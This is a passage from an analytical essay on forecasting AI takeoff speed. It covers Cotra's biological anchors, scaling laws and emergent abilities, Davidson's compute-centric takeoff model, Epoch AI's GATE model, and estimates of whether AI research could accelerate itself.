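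Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, also rejected that idea. He expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant, just as no amount of engine power would have made up for not knowing how to build an aeroplane. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such change has happened so far.

### Which levels developers have passed

Training Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations, more than the unadjusted lifetime figure of 10^24. Epoch AI estimates about 2 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and about 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025), one of the highest published estimates. Developers have stopped disclosing these numbers, and larger models without a public estimate probably exist.

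Cotra stated her anchors in terms of 2020 algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, Grok 4's training run was worth about 243 times as much as the same run in 2020, or 1.2 × 10^29 operations. The last column of the table shows when a developer starting from there would reach each anchor if effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year:

| Anchor | Median (FLOP) | Multiple of Grok 4's compute | Multiple after adjusting for algorithms | Year reached |
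|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10^28 | 20 | 0.08 | passed |
| Short horizon | 10^31 | 20,000 | 80 | 2027 |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 6 million | 25,000 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 60 million | 250,000 | 2030 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 200 billion | 800 million | 2034 |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 200 trillion | 800 billion | 2037 |

The later dates are not realistic, because spending can't grow that fast for so long. Suppose a training run cost $500 million in 2025 and the price of compute keeps falling at the rate Cotra assumed. The medium-horizon run would cost about $90 billion, which is within her limit of 1 per cent of American GDP. The long-horizon run would cost about $3 trillion, ten times that limit.

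Only the lifetime anchor has been tested. Developers passed it without causing an economic transformation like the Industrial Revolution, so it was a false alarm. This would not have surprised Cotra, who gave the anchor a weight of only 5 per cent and thought that, if it were true, world growth might jump from 3 to 30 per cent a year. The models that passed it are still far more capable than anything available in 2020, and a forecaster who had predicted useful rather than transformative AI at that level of compute would have been right.

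Astral Codex Ten also considers the short-horizon anchor refuted, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people hours and are still not human-level. This confuses the length of the tasks a finished model can do with Cotra's horizon, which is the amount of experience needed for one learning signal during training. A model trained mostly on one-second predictions might handle an hour-long task. The short-horizon anchor also requires about 80 times the effective compute of Grok 4, so it remains untested.

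Laws that use FLOP thresholds, such as the European Union's 10^25, select models for oversight and do not forecast takeoff.

### Smooth laws and abrupt abilities

The case for using compute as a predictor rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as its developer uses more data and parameters. A standard version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

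L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters, D is now the number of words or word fragments in the training data, and A and B are constants. E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never entirely predictable. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D. If a developer divides compute well between parameters and data, each tenfold increase cuts the removable part of the loss by about 30 per cent.

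This makes compute a much better guide than investment was for Rostow. A developer can train several small models, fit a line to their losses, and predict the loss of a far larger model before paying to train it. But the line has no threshold, much as the Harrod–Domar model had none at an investment rate of 10 per cent. Loss falls gradually as compute grows, so if compute causes a sudden change, it must come from how abilities depend on loss.

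*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) argued that abilities often appear suddenly as models grow, citing tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. GPT-3 models began to do simple arithmetic at about 2 × 10^22 training operations, but models in Google's LaMDA family needed about 10^23. So even in the best examples of a compute threshold, its level depended on the type of model.

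*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that most of the apparent jumps in language models' abilities came from how the tests were scored. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each digit right 50 per cent of the time scores 0.1 per cent. At 80 per cent per digit it scores 11 per cent, and at 95 per cent it scores 60 per cent. The skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many of the jumps disappeared.

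The reply explains the jumps, but they still matter. A bank can't use a sum with one wrong digit, and a program with one serious bug may not run. If a job has many steps that all have to be right, a steady gain in reliability can make AI useful for it quite suddenly. To predict when that will happen, though, a forecaster needs to know the number of steps and the model's accuracy at each one, as well as the compute used to train the model.

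Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) gave a different explanation for sudden jumps in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*. They trained the same small networks many times from different random starting points. At some sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned the general rule and one that hadn't. The probability of learning it rose gradually with network size, but anyone who trained each size only once could have seen a sudden jump. On this account, a jump in an individual model's ability can be real and abrupt, but compute predicts only its probability.

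Broader measures of ability have looked smoother. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family use the same algorithms, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. The paper measures ability by METR's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for software tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. Over about four orders of magnitude of compute, the time horizon rose in nearly a straight line when both were plotted on logarithmic scales. A single slope explained 91 per cent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and tests. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the time horizon by about 2.8. The line bent slightly downwards at the highest levels of compute,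 whereas a takeoff would bend it upwards.

### The change of trend in 2024

But capabilities have sped up once in a way that training compute doesn't readily explain. *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many tests, rose about 90 per cent faster after April 2024 than before. Astral Codex Ten sees a similar bend in METR's time horizons around 2024 and links it to test-time compute, which means letting a model work on a problem for longer before it answers.

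In reasoning training, developers give a model problems whose answers a computer can check and reward it for correct answers, which teaches it to work through long chains of steps. Some of the resulting gain comes from compute used when the model runs, which estimates of training compute don't include.

According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in February 2025. OpenAI seems to have used a smaller base model for GPT-5 and put more effort into reasoning training. GPT-5 still did better on most tests, so ranking the two models by training compute would probably have put them in the wrong order.

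The dates fit less well, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024, five months after Epoch AI's estimated turning point. That estimate could easily be off by several months, since only a few leading models come out each year. But other things changed in the same period, including the quality of training data, and the tests favour mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check and reasoning training helps most. Reasoning training probably explains a good part of the faster trend, but we can't tell how much from the timing.

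Reasoning training also can't keep producing faster growth by itself. If a developer starts by spending 1 per cent as much compute on it as on the rest of training, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9 per cent. After another tenfold increase the two are equal, and from then on reasoning training can grow only about as fast as the total budget. A new method can therefore speed up progress for a few years without changing the long-run trend. Astral Codex Ten says the change was too small to matter for Bio Anchors, which covers twelve or more orders of magnitude. That is reasonable for a forecast of 2050, but less so for one made two years ahead.

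### If the growth of compute slows

Whitfill and colleagues built a model in which capability follows compute directly. It has no threshold at all, and relates the growth rate of METR's time horizon to the growth rate of compute. Write γ for the effect of compute on the time horizon, so that 1 per cent more effective compute raises it by γ per cent. Then

growth of time horizon = γ × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithms)

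For algorithms they use the ideas equation, with the compute spent on experiments as the research input R. In the long run, algorithms then grow at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute, as technology did with population in Kremer's model. If compute for training and for experiments grows at the same rate, then

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

The comparison of Llama and Qwen models gives a γ of about 0.45, and another study of OpenAI gave a λ/β of about 0.95. These values give a multiplier of about 0.9, so capability grows almost as fast as compute, and halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon.

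OpenAI's own projections, as reported in the press, imply that compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. On the simple trend, AI systems would reach a one-month time horizon at a 50 per cent success rate in 2029. With the projected slowdown, they would reach it in 2033. Requiring an 80 per cent success rate increases the delay from four years to seven, because more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown begins.

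The evidence that capability and compute have kept pace is weak, because both rose exponentially from 2019 to 2025 along with much else in the industry, such as the number of researchers. The comparison within model families is better evidence, but it tests only γ, not whether experimental compute drives algorithmic progress. The model also assumes that the time horizon grew at a constant rate, doubling about every seven months. If that growth sped up in 2024 while compute kept growing at its earlier rate, the multiplier isn't constant, and a forecast based on the average from 2019 to 2025 could underestimate the pace of progress.

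Whitfill and colleagues' most important assumption is that experimental compute is the only input that limits algorithmic progress. They acknowledge that this rules out a software-only singularity, an AI takeoff in which algorithms improve ever faster without more chips. In an appendix, they add human researchers to the model and find that halving the growth of compute would still cut the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent. But the number of researchers in that version grows at a rate set outside the model, so better AI doesn't increase it. The predicted delays therefore can't count as evidence against such a takeoff. They apply only as long as AI systems that do research cannot make up for a shortage of experiments.

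## Davidson's model of takeoff from effective compute

Cotra forecast when developers could afford to train a transformative model, but not how quickly AI would improve as that date approached. Her forecast also made little allowance for AI systems helping with AI research. Tom Davidson addressed both gaps in a report that Open Philanthropy released in January 2023. His median estimate was that it would take about three years to get from AI that could do a fifth of the world's mental work to AI that could do all of it.

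### The two compute levels

Davidson measures AI by the share of cognitive tasks it "could readily" automate, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that depends on the brain. For a plumber, that includes diagnosing a problem and deciding how to fix it, but not the physical work. A task counts as readily automatable, whether or not firms actually automate it, if they would profit from switching to AI and could do so within a year, and if there are enough chips to replace everyone who does the task.

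Takeoff is then the time from 20 per cent to 100 per cent. Davidson called the starting point "fairly arbitrary". He thought AI might reach 5 per cent through a few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, and that at 50 per cent it might already be transforming the world. Labour receives roughly half of world output, which is about $100 trillion a year, so AI at the 20 per cent level could add about $10 trillion a year.

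Davidson's best guess is that full automation requires a training run of 10^36 operations with 2020 algorithms. He took Cotra's distribution and raised it tenfold, since doing every task is harder than transforming the economy. His best guess for automating 20 per cent of tasks is 10^32. The gap between them is four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000), and he thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude was plausible.

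Nobody has trained either system, so the evidence about the gap is indirect. GPT-3 used about 300 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that two improvements of that size might cover the gap, which would make it about five orders of magnitude. Evidence from brain size suggests a gap of about two orders of magnitude. Among people, a brain 10 per cent bigger is associated with about 5 more IQ points. Davidson extrapolates, heroically by his own admission, that a brain ten times as big would add 120 points, and an AI model ten times as large might need a hundred times the training compute. The gap is more than five orders of magnitude if a fifth of tasks need only short-horizon training, in Cotra's sense, and the rest need long-horizon training.

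The gap may also be smaller because it is hard to hand over part of an office job without reorganising the rest. AI that can usefully do a fifth of the work may therefore be nearly good enough to do all of it.

### How effective compute grows

The effective compute in the largest training run is the product of three things:

effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent

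Their growth rates therefore add together. Davidson assumed that investors and governments would at some point "wake up" to the value of AI, and that spending would then grow faster. World spending on computing for AI would double every three years, and the largest training run's share of it would triple each year until it reached a cap. Annual spending on hardware research would grow by about 17 per cent a year, and each doubling of the cumulative total would yield about five doublings in operations per dollar. For software, each doubling of cumulative research yields about 1.25 doublings in efficiency. If that total grows by 25 per cent a year, efficiency grows by 31 per cent and doubles every 2.2 years.

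The investor wake-up happens when AI could automate 6 per cent of tasks, according to the main text of the summary, or 3 per cent, according to a footnote. This is a threshold in the level of automation, whereas almost everything else in the model changes smoothly. Davidson assumed the threshold, and nothing in the equations explains why investors should change their behaviour at that point.

The model also has three feedback loops. Better AI raises output, which pays for larger training runs, and it speeds up research on both chips and algorithms. To see how large the effect on research could be, suppose AI does a share x of the tasks. People move to the remaining 1 − x, so each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − x) times as many people. If AI systems only match that amount of work on their own tasks, total output also rises by a factor of 1/(1 − x). If AI labour is unlimited, the tasks that people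 still do hold back the total, and with Davidson's elasticity of 0.67 (ρ = −0.5) the factor is

1/(1 − x)^(1 − 1/ρ) = 1/(1 − x)³

Automating half of the tasks thus multiplies output by 2 to 8, and automating three-quarters multiplies it by 4 to 64. The full model lowers these figures by assuming that machines do some tasks that neither people nor AI can do. If AI labour were unlimited but the number of machines stayed the same, GDP would rise only about sixfold and hardware research about a hundredfold. Davidson called these figures a "wild guess".

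### A worked example

The simplest version of the model estimates the length of takeoff by dividing the effective compute gap by the yearly growth in effective compute. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* give a median gap of 3.5 orders of magnitude and growth of 1.3 orders of magnitude a year, so takeoff lasts a little under three years. It lasts six months in an aggressive case, with a gap of 1 and growth of 2, and 16 years in a conservative case, with a gap of 8 and growth of 0.5.

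These sums use a constant speed. Suppose instead that growth starts from what human investment alone would produce, which Davidson puts at about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year on average, and that AI then speeds it up. Let the gap be four, and let each tenfold increase in effective compute automate another 20 per cent of tasks. Without AI's help, each tenfold increase takes two years. If progress speeds up by 1/(1 − x), the lower of the two estimates above, each one takes two years multiplied by the average share of tasks still left to people:

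| Effective compute | Tasks AI could automate | Years at constant speed | Years with AI's help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^32 to 10^33 | 20% to 40% | 2 | 1.4 |
| 10^33 to 10^34 | 40% to 60% | 2 | 1.0 |
| 10^34 to 10^35 | 60% to 80% | 2 | 0.6 |
| 10^35 to 10^36 | 80% to 100% | 2 | 0.2 |
| Total | | 8 | 3.2 |

Takeoff is 2.5 times as fast with AI's help, and most of the time saved comes near the end. This example leaves out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, but Davidson's full simulations gave about the same speedup.

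The example also shows why one compute level isn't enough for this forecast. If full automation still takes 10^36 operations, takeoff lasts 1.6 years when AI reaches 20 per cent automation at 10^34 operations, but 4.8 years when it does so at 10^30. Someone who knew only the upper level and how fast effective compute was growing could estimate when full automation would arrive, but not how suddenly. In the full model, if the upper level is fixed, a narrower gap between the two levels makes takeoff faster but delays full automation, because AI starts to help with research later.

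### How long takeoff lasts

With Davidson's best guesses, the full model gives a takeoff lasting about 12 years from human investment alone and about five once AI helps. He also ran 10,000 simulations with different values for each parameter. Their median takeoff was shorter, at 2.9 years, partly because he threw out combinations that implied AI could already automate more than 1 per cent of the economy, which reduced the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. Some simulations also made AI research easier to automate than other work, so AI progress had already sped up by the time takeoff began.

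Davidson adjusted the results for what the model leaves out. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff in under a year, mostly to allow for a sudden jump in capability. He otherwise lengthened takeoff by about 30 per cent to allow for practical delays.

| Chance that takeoff is at least this fast | Simulations (years) | Davidson's own estimate (years) | His estimate for AI research tasks only (years) |
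|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 | 12 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 | 25 |

(The simulation figures count only the runs that reach full automation by 2100.)

The amount of compute needed for full automation affects the length of takeoff more than any other parameter, including the gap. This is partly because the gap can't be wider than the distance between today's systems and full automation. Also, if full automation needs less compute, the largest training run will still use a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, and developers can raise that share quickly. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to about 10^31 operations, the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years and the median date of full automation moved from 2043 to 2034.

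The next inputs after the gap are the extent to which extra researchers duplicate each other's work and the returns to software research. Astral Codex Ten tried different settings in the online version and found that most of them changed the date of the acceleration without removing it. The preset "conservative" settings did remove it, even with the duplication and bottleneck parameters returned to their normal values. So the acceleration depends on the inputs, but none of the obvious parameters seems to determine it alone.

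### Objections to the gap and the equations

Davidson published his report with outside comments. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, one expert reviewer found the work thoughtful but compared it to an attempt in 1750 to forecast the Industrial Revolution without knowing about electricity or computers.

The reviewer's most serious criticism concerned the evidence for the gap, which should reflect the distance between the easiest and hardest tasks for AI, relative to people. The compute separating a weak Go program from a strong one is poor evidence of that distance, because it concerns only one kind of ability. Brain size gives only a lower limit, because AI can be far better than people at one task and far worse at another. Davidson had in effect averaged several lower limits, when he should have given most weight to the highest. Some language tests already seemed to need about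 four orders of magnitude more compute than others, and work across the whole economy is much more varied. I think the reviewer is right, and that this makes a gap of more than four orders of magnitude, and so a slower takeoff, more likely than Davidson's figures imply.

Davidson himself had listed a related argument for a slow takeoff. In chess, Go and draughts, computers took decades to go from the level of a weak human player to that of the best. He replied that weak players are rarely paid to play, so only the top of the range matters for the economy, and that investment in those programs grew more slowly. He still called it a "very important topic for further investigation".

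The reviewer also doubted that software and hardware gains simply multiply. The gain from replacing the LSTM, an older type of language model, with the transformer grew with the amount of compute, and would be about 150 times as large at 10^36 operations as at 10^24. Three such advances would multiply effective compute by about three million beyond what the model allows. This objection suggests faster progress, as does the reviewer's suspicion that some new trick for using language models might bring full automation within the decade.

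Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, expect a different kind of jump. They argue that a small change in design might produce a huge change in ability, because humans can build rockets and chimpanzees can't, though their brains are built alike. Davidson replied that this is a single example and that evolution differs from research in important ways. He estimated about a 6 per cent chance of a jump near human level equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. His model can't produce such a jump, because capability in it rises smoothly with compute.

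Another difficulty is that an ever-faster loop requires the delay between inventing something and using it to shrink towards zero. The reviewer wanted Davidson to argue that this would happen or to model the delays directly. Davidson instead allowed for delays by narrowing the gap, and expected them to be short in AI research, which faces fewer regulations and no wary customers. That is plausible for software, but less so for new chip factories.

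A forecaster also can't measure the gap in effective compute until takeoff is over, because its lower end becomes known only when AI can automate 20 per cent of tasks and its upper end only when AI can automate all of them. Even then, no statistics record the share of tasks that AI *could* automate. Davidson inferred that it was below 1 per cent because the AI market was worth only $10 billion to $100 billion a year, but Astral Codex Ten pointed out that AI companies capture only part of the value of their products and give some of them away. If sales lag far behind ability, takeoff could begin without anyone being able to tell when.

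### The early predictions against events

The reviewer suggested running the model from 2012 to see whether it reproduced the next ten years, and looking for surprising predictions that could be tested by about 2027. Enough time has passed to check a few of those predictions.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expected the wake-up in about 2034. In 2023, the blog described that date as far too late and suggested that the change would probably be gradual and had already begun. Investment did surge once AI looked valuable, as Davidson predicted, but many years earlier than he expected.

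Raw training compute stayed close to its trend. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations. That is about 40 times as much as Google's PaLM used in 2022, which means compute grew nearly fourfold each year, about the same rate as in the previous decade.

Davidson followed Cotra in assuming slow algorithmic progress, so his model shares the largest error in her forecast. Most measurements available to him showed algorithmic efficiency doubling every one to two years, and he described his own figure of 2.5 years as conservative. The slides, which used recent trends, estimated that effective compute had grown about tenfold a year over the previous decade. This is close to the 10.7-fold annual growth that Astral Codex Ten later reported, so the slides' rough estimate was more accurate on this point than the full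 model.

With this correction, developers may reach Davidson's levels much sooner than he estimated. In his best-guess scenario, AI reaches 20 per cent automation in about 2039 and full automation in 2044. Grok 4's training run in 2025 was worth about 1.2 × 10^29 operations in 2020 terms. If effective compute keeps growing 10.7-fold a year from there, developers will reach his 20 per cent level in 2028 and, even without AI's help, his full-automation level just under four years later. This calculation doesn't test whether 10^32 and 10^36 operations are the right levels.

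One of the reviewer's requests was that Davidson turn on a feature that lets developers make up for a smaller training run by using more compute when they run the finished model. OpenAI had found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. Turning the feature on moved the forecast date of full automation about five years earlier, but Davidson left it off in his main results. The request looks better in hindsight because reasoning models have relied heavily on this tradeoff since 2024.

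### GATE and investment that responds to returns

After the wake-up, spending in Davidson's model grows at rates he chose, whether or not the investment pays off. He called these assumptions "hacky". Epoch AI, which had programmed his model, replaced them in its Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (GATE), released in March 2025.

The technical paper *GATE* (2025) models the world economy as if an imaginary planner ran it. The planner continually divides output among consumption, computing hardware, hardware research, software research and ordinary capital such as factories. It aims to maximise the value of consumption over all future years, with later years counting for less. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly what each investment will bring, so it spends more on AI when the expected gain from automation is larger. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year. If automating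 all their work were worth about that much annually, having it one year earlier would justify up to $50 trillion of extra spending, before any discount for waiting.

Rising costs keep the planner from buying all the chips at once. If z measures new purchases relative to the existing stock of computing, the total cost is proportional to

(1 + z)^χ − 1

The paper considers values of χ above 2. With χ = 3, tripling the number of chips (z from 1 to 3) raises the cost ninefold, from 7 to 63 units. Hardware also loses about 30 per cent of its value each year.

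GATE takes its link between compute and automation from Davidson. The share of tasks that AI can do stays at its initial level until effective compute reaches a lower threshold, then rises by the same number of percentage points with each tenfold increase in effective compute until it reaches 100 per cent at an upper threshold. Investment is now an output of the model, but the two thresholds are still inputs, and both are uncertain.

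Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that world output can grow by more than 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks. Growth above 30 per cent requires automating about 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. They then added three more cautious assumptions to the model: developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and workers can't move to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones. With these assumptions together, growth was still 12 per cent a year at 40 per cent automation.

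Potlogea and Ho don't believe the model's exact figures. Its default settings give growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which they consider extremely unlikely. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the announcement of the model, recommends using the results only as a qualitative description. GATE leaves out technical progress outside AI, and including it would make growth faster. It also assumes that AI can replace workers in every task without robots or other equipment, which makes growth too fast. The model also omits the supply of training data, the time firms need to adopt new technology and the market power of AI companies.

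The planner's spending is furthest from reality. Under the default settings, it invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 per cent of world output. One of the largest commitments at the time was the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had promised for their Stargate data centres. When the model allows for investors' doubts and for benefits that developers can't capture, the share falls only to about 15 per cent. Wachter and Wachter cite a forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the whole industry will spend "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". Even that would be a fraction of GATE's figure for 2025.

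Potlogea and Ho take the difference as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They suggest that investors may also fear regulation or taxes, or may see a flaw in the model that its authors have missed. I put more weight on the flaw. A planner who knows that enough compute will automate all work has good reason to spend a quarter of world output to get there. Investors don't know that, or how much compute is enough, and the history of Davidson's gap gives them little reason for confidence.

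GATE also can't represent an AI takeoff that stays within research, with algorithms improving rapidly while GDP barely changes. In the model, software can improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only under settings that let the whole economy grow by more than 1,000 per cent a year.

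## Whether AI research can accelerate itself

In Davidson's model and in GATE, chips, spending and algorithms all grow together, so a fast takeoff could come from any of them. Much of the research since 2025 has focused on the narrower question of whether AI systems could keep speeding up AI research without any additional chips, which researchers call a software-driven intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues concentrate on it because a developer can put a better AI system to work on its own research almost immediately, while new chips take years of manufacturing and construction.

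### AI labour in the ideas equation

Take the ideas equation, g = c·R^λ·A^(−β), and suppose that AI systems do all the research. The amount they do depends on how much compute they run on, C, and on how much work they get out of each unit of it, A. So R = C·A, and

g = c·C^λ·A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so progress speeds up only if the returns ratio r = λ/β exceeds 1. With β = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, that factor is 1.07, so each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before. With λ = 0.4, each doubling takes about 7 per cent longer. If the first doubling takes a year, the next few years look like this:

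| λ | r | Fourth doubling takes | First ten doublings take | Eleventh doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 9.7 months | 7.5 years | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 12 months | 10 years | 12 months |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 14.8 months | 13.9 years | 24 months |

The rows differ enormously in the long run, since the top row would fit infinitely many doublings into 15 years. But nothing abrupt happens as r passes 1, and a forecaster with rough data could hardly tell the rows apart for the first few years.

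More compute speeds up progress in this model but doesn't change the condition, because C only multiplies the growth rate. With λ = 0.4, a hundred times as much compute makes progress 6.3 times as fast, and progress still slows with each doubling of algorithmic efficiency. But it slows so gradually that algorithms would have to become 100 million times as efficient before the pace fell back to what it was before the compute was added. Most people living through that would call it a takeoff, even though r was below 1 throughout.

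Switching from human to AI researchers could have a similar effect. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers and cost the same to run as today's systems, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers or more, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. If research labour grew a thousandfold and λ were 0.6, progress would become 63 times as fast. The returns ratio, r, would affect only what happened after that jump.

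Authors define r differently, so their values of r aren't directly comparable. With λ = 1 and β = 0.5, r is 2 here but 1.5 by Ord's definition. Ord points out that the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour and leaves out any rise in the intelligence of the AI systems. He regards the equation as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making their successors smarter.

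### Estimates of the returns ratio

Nobody has yet run AI research on AI labour alone, so researchers estimate r from the years when people did the work. If research input grew steadily at a rate g_R and efficiency grew steadily at g_A, then

r = g_A / g_R

This follows from the ideas equation, because efficiency can grow at a steady rate only if that rate is λ/β times the growth rate of research input. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year. Staff and experimental compute at the leading developers also roughly triple each year, which gives r = 1.

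That result is no more reliable than the efficiency estimate it uses. The same paper lists other estimates of efficiency growth for frontier models, from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year. With the same estimate for research inputs, r would be between 0.83 and 2.1.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, sets a new estimate beside earlier ones:

| What the estimate measures | Central estimate of r | Range |
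|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Mainly the efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

The last row is Tadepalli's own. It differs in kind from the others because the number of AI researchers a developer can run depends on the compute needed to use a model, whereas most earlier work measured the compute needed to train one.

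Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. That row probably deserves the most weight, because language models are the closest of these to the systems that would do the research, but its data cover a short period and few developers. The range comes from a study by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, whose central estimates ran from 1.2 to 1.9 across three subfields. Chan and colleagues rely on that study and calculate that if r stayed at those levels after full automation and nothing else held research back, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years.

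In the top row of the first table, where r is 1.2, the same tenfold increase would take 13 years. Both calculations can be right, because r gives only the ratio of λ to β, not their difference or the starting speed. Two forecasters who agree on r can therefore disagree by a decade about when progress becomes dramatic.

The estimates also use different measures of research input. Tadepalli counts only staff, which grew about 2.4-fold a year. But developers were also running many more experiments in those years, and some of the progress must have come from them. If r is calculated as though staff produced all of the progress, it will overstate what extra AI labour could achieve without extra experiments.

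### When a level of automation acts as a threshold

So far AI has done all the research or none of it. Suppose instead that AI does a share x of the tasks and a fixed number of people, L, do the rest. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is exactly 1, research output is

R = L^(1−x)·(C·A)^x

Substituting this into the ideas equation changes the exponent on A to xλ − β. Progress then speeds up by itself only if x is greater than β/λ, which equals 1/r.

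In this case a level of automation does act as a threshold. If r is 1.2, acceleration begins when AI does 83 per cent of the research. If r is 1.9, it begins at 53 per cent, and if r is below 1, no level is enough. A forecaster could track the automated share, but would need to know r to locate the threshold. The estimates above allow a threshold as low as about half, or none at all.

If the elasticity is below 1, as most modellers assume, automating a fixed share of tasks short of 100 per cent can't keep the acceleration going, because the tasks left to people increasingly limit total output. At Davidson's elasticity of 0.67, even unlimited AI labour can't multiply research output by more than 1/(1 − x)³, where x is the share of tasks automated, so automating 90 per cent of tasks raises output at most a thousandfold. That would still allow a very large burst of progress, but it would fade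 unless AI kept taking over the remaining tasks.

Developers have already run into this problem on a small scale. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic's AI systems now produce so much code that human review has become the bottleneck. The company calls this a case of Amdahl's law, which means that when one step of a process speeds up, the next slowest step limits the whole. If writing code took half of a team's time and AI made it ten times as fast, the team would finish its work only 1.8 times as fast.

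Jones (2025) similarly argues that AI's effect on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. A single number for "automation" measures only the first.

Tadepalli uses the ceiling to add a second condition. The usual condition, that r exceed 1, means efficiency has to improve fast enough to keep adding AI labour. The share of tasks left to people also has to shrink fast enough to keep raising the ceiling. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress, while growth in the automated share alone spreads the same compute over more tasks without adding labour.

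The second condition also requires its own ratio to exceed 1. Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates the speed of automation from METR's time horizons and the lengths of the 96 tasks METR uses to measure them. On these figures, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. After removing the part of the trend that comes from extra compute, the capability ratio is 3.45, far above the 1.07 for efficiency.

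When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within the published ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations. He warns against reading this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. A reduction of about 6 per cent would bring the central efficiency ratio down to the threshold of 1, and the rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome. He considers the finding that efficiency is the tighter of the two constraints more robust, since it held in 80 per cent of simulations.

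The capability estimate seems weaker than its high value suggests. METR assembled its tasks to test AI systems, so the spread of task lengths depends on what METR chose to include. Real research may contain many more long tasks, such as deciding over several months which direction to pursue. In that case, each doubling of the time horizon would automate less of the remaining work. Tadepalli's range for the capability ratio, 0.60 to 8.22, includes values at which AI research would fail to accelerate itself.

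### Research that needs experiments

Both of Tadepalli's conditions leave out the compute that researchers use to test their ideas. If more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, a large increase in AI labour will speed up research even with the same number of chips. Otherwise, most of the added labour will be wasted. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure whether thinking can make up for that shortage.

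They collected data on four AI developers: OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek for 2023 and 2024. The main regressions use 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies can easily replace people with compute, they should have responded by using far more compute per employee. The relationship is

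ln(K/H) = σ·ln(w/p) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is pay and p is the price of compute. An elasticity σ of 2 means that when researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a company uses 2 per cent more compute per person.

In this first version σ came out at 2.58, which means compute and labour are good substitutes. But a bigger model needs bigger experiments, because results from a tiny model may not hold for a large one. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version, in which research depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest model. They calculate this number by dividing research compute by training compute and multiplying by an allowance for what researchers can learn from smaller runs. If research compute is a third of training compute, and experiments a thousandth of full size are informative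 enough, the company can run 333 of them. If the largest model needs ten times as much training compute, the same amount of research compute is enough for only 33.

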